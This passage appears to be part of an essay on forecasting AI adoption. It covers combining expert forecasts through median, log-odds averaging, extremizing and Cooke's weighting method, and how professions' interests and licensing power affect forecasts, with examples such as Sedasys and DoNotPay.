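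The hardest case is when AI changes how a company organises the work. An insurer could pay customers automatically whenever a nearby weather station records a severe storm, leaving no claims to settle. Claims handlers might be right about how slowly claims departments adopt AI and still lose their jobs to a company without a claims department. Most factory engineers of the early 1890s had the same difficulty when they pictured electric motors in buildings designed for line shafts.

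One remedy is to let the groups learn from each other before they answer. In 2021 Savage and colleagues proposed that technical experts and experts on adoption and public policy take turns working on a forecast, with each group considering what the other had said. This goes further than Tichy's advice to survey a mixed panel. In a pilot study, forecasters who received briefings on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help.

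Experts' ranges are usually too narrow, so the wider ranges in the pilot were probably an improvement. But wider ranges are not necessarily better forecasts, since anyone can avoid being wrong by giving a range too wide to be useful. The pilot also tested only briefings, not the full exchange between two groups of experts.

### Combining answers from several people

Each number in the split should come from more than one person, and there are several ways to combine their answers. The simplest is the median, the middle answer. Another is to average the log-odds. A probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so 20% is 0.25, or one to four. With n forecasters, the calculation is:

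L = (1/n) Σ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)), and combined probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Suppose three people give probabilities of 0.1%, 30% and 40%. Their plain average is 23%, the median is 30%, and averaging their log-odds gives 6%. If the first person had said 1%, the log-odds result would be 12%, and the median would still be 30%. Averaging log-odds is useful if the first person knows about a law that will almost certainly block the technology, and harmful if they were careless.

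On 847 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, the methods had these Brier scores:

| Method | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Average log-odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |

Averaging log-odds did best, but giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the averaging method. Recency probably matters even more for AI, because the systems have changed so much that a two-year-old opinion is based on very different ones.

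A combined forecast should sometimes be more extreme than any of the individual forecasts. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains this with a coin that may favour heads or tails to any degree. An expert who has seen it land heads once should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. If two experts saw the same toss, their combined answer should still be 2/3, but if they saw different tosses that both landed heads, it should be 3/4. AI experts who have all read the same test results are like the experts who saw the same toss, while an AI engineer and a nurse may be more like those who saw different tosses.

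*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves, for a model of forecasters with different information, that moving their combined forecast slightly away from 50% is more likely to help than to hurt. Pushing forecasts away from 50% improved them in a 2014 test by Ville Satopää and colleagues on 69 geopolitical questions, but a strong push made the log-odds score slightly worse on the Metaculus questions.

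**Cooke's method.** Roger Cooke, a Dutch-based mathematician, developed a way to give more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. The organiser knows the answers, or will soon, and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45% of the time, between the middle and high values 45% of the time, and above the high value 5% of the time. Call these shares pᵢ, and call the shares the expert actually achieved on N questions sᵢ. Then:

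accuracy = probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. As *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, a World Health Organization study that used the method, explains, each expert's weight is

weight = (accuracy × informativeness) / (sum of accuracy × informativeness over all experts)

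Narrower ranges are more informative, and experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight. Suppose that, of ten true values, 1, 4, 4 and 1 fall in one expert's four intervals, and 2, 3, 3 and 2 fall in another's. Their accuracy scores are 0.83 and 0.10. If the second expert passes the cut-off and her ranges are twice as informative, she still gets only about a fifth of their combined weight.

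Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, examined 49 studies with 530 experts. About three quarters of the experts were so poorly calibrated that chance was unlikely to explain it. The researchers weighted the experts with Cooke's method, using 80% of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the results. These weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes an earlier comparison for scoring experts on the same questions that set their weights, and for using the method's own measure of success. Scoring on separate questions partly addresses the first criticism, but the second still applies.

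Cooke and his co-authors also measured how far the forecasts were from the truth. A plain average of the experts' middle values had a typical error 1.65 times as large as the best version of Cooke's method. The method therefore cut the error by about 39%, though they describe it as a 65% reduction. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights cut it by about 32%, so most of the gain came from asking for ranges. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites other studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives, or only slightly worse.

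A panel on AI and insurance could use test questions such as what share of claims a large insurer settled last year without a human decision. But an expert who knows the industry well today may still misjudge what it will look like in 2032. The test questions also need to be fairly independent of each other. If a test consisted of four questions about how fast language models improve, one lucky guess about that speed could make someone look like an expert. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this problem.

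### Interests, licences and forecasts that change the outcome

AI builders profit when customers and investors expect a lot from AI, and practitioners want to protect their jobs and the value of their training. People's views can affect their forecasts even when they have no money at stake. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, more conservative forecasters made larger errors. A forecast is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interest, as Robert Kaiser's 1992 memo to *The Washington Post* did.

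Some practitioners can also help make their forecasts come true, because their professions influence who may do the work. In 2013 American regulators approved Sedasys, a Johnson & Johnson machine that sedated patients during colonoscopies. The anaesthesiologists' association had opposed it, and the regulators required someone trained in anaesthesia to be available nearby. The company stopped selling it in 2016 because few hospitals had bought it. An anaesthesiologist who predicted in 2010 that the machine would fail would have been right, partly because the profession opposed it.

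Professions sometimes have good reasons to object to AI even when they also have work to protect, as lawyers did in the case of DoNotPay, a legal software company. In January 2023 its head, Joshua Browder, cancelled a plan to have AI coach a defendant through a traffic case, and said that bar officials had threatened him with jail. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its "robot lawyer" performed as well as a human one, and the company agreed to pay $193,000.

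Licensed professions' power over the rules is a reason to give their views on adoption more weight than those of workers who have no such control. It helps to ask them separately how quickly AI would spread under today's rules and how likely those rules are to last. A doctor may be able to answer the first question, but the answer to the second depends on legislators, courts and voters, as it did for New York's taxi owners.

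Builders can also help make their own forecasts come true. Chip companies used Gordon Moore's prediction of steady improvement as a schedule for their research, and Moore later called it more or less self-fulfilling. An AI company that convinces investors that powerful AI is near can use their money to buy more computers, which may make powerful AI arrive sooner.

How people respond to a forecast can also affect whether it comes true. If most medical students had followed Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice and avoided radiology, hospitals would now have fewer radiologists and a stronger reason to let AI read scans alone. The students who trained anyway have made it easier for hospitals to keep a doctor responsible for every report.
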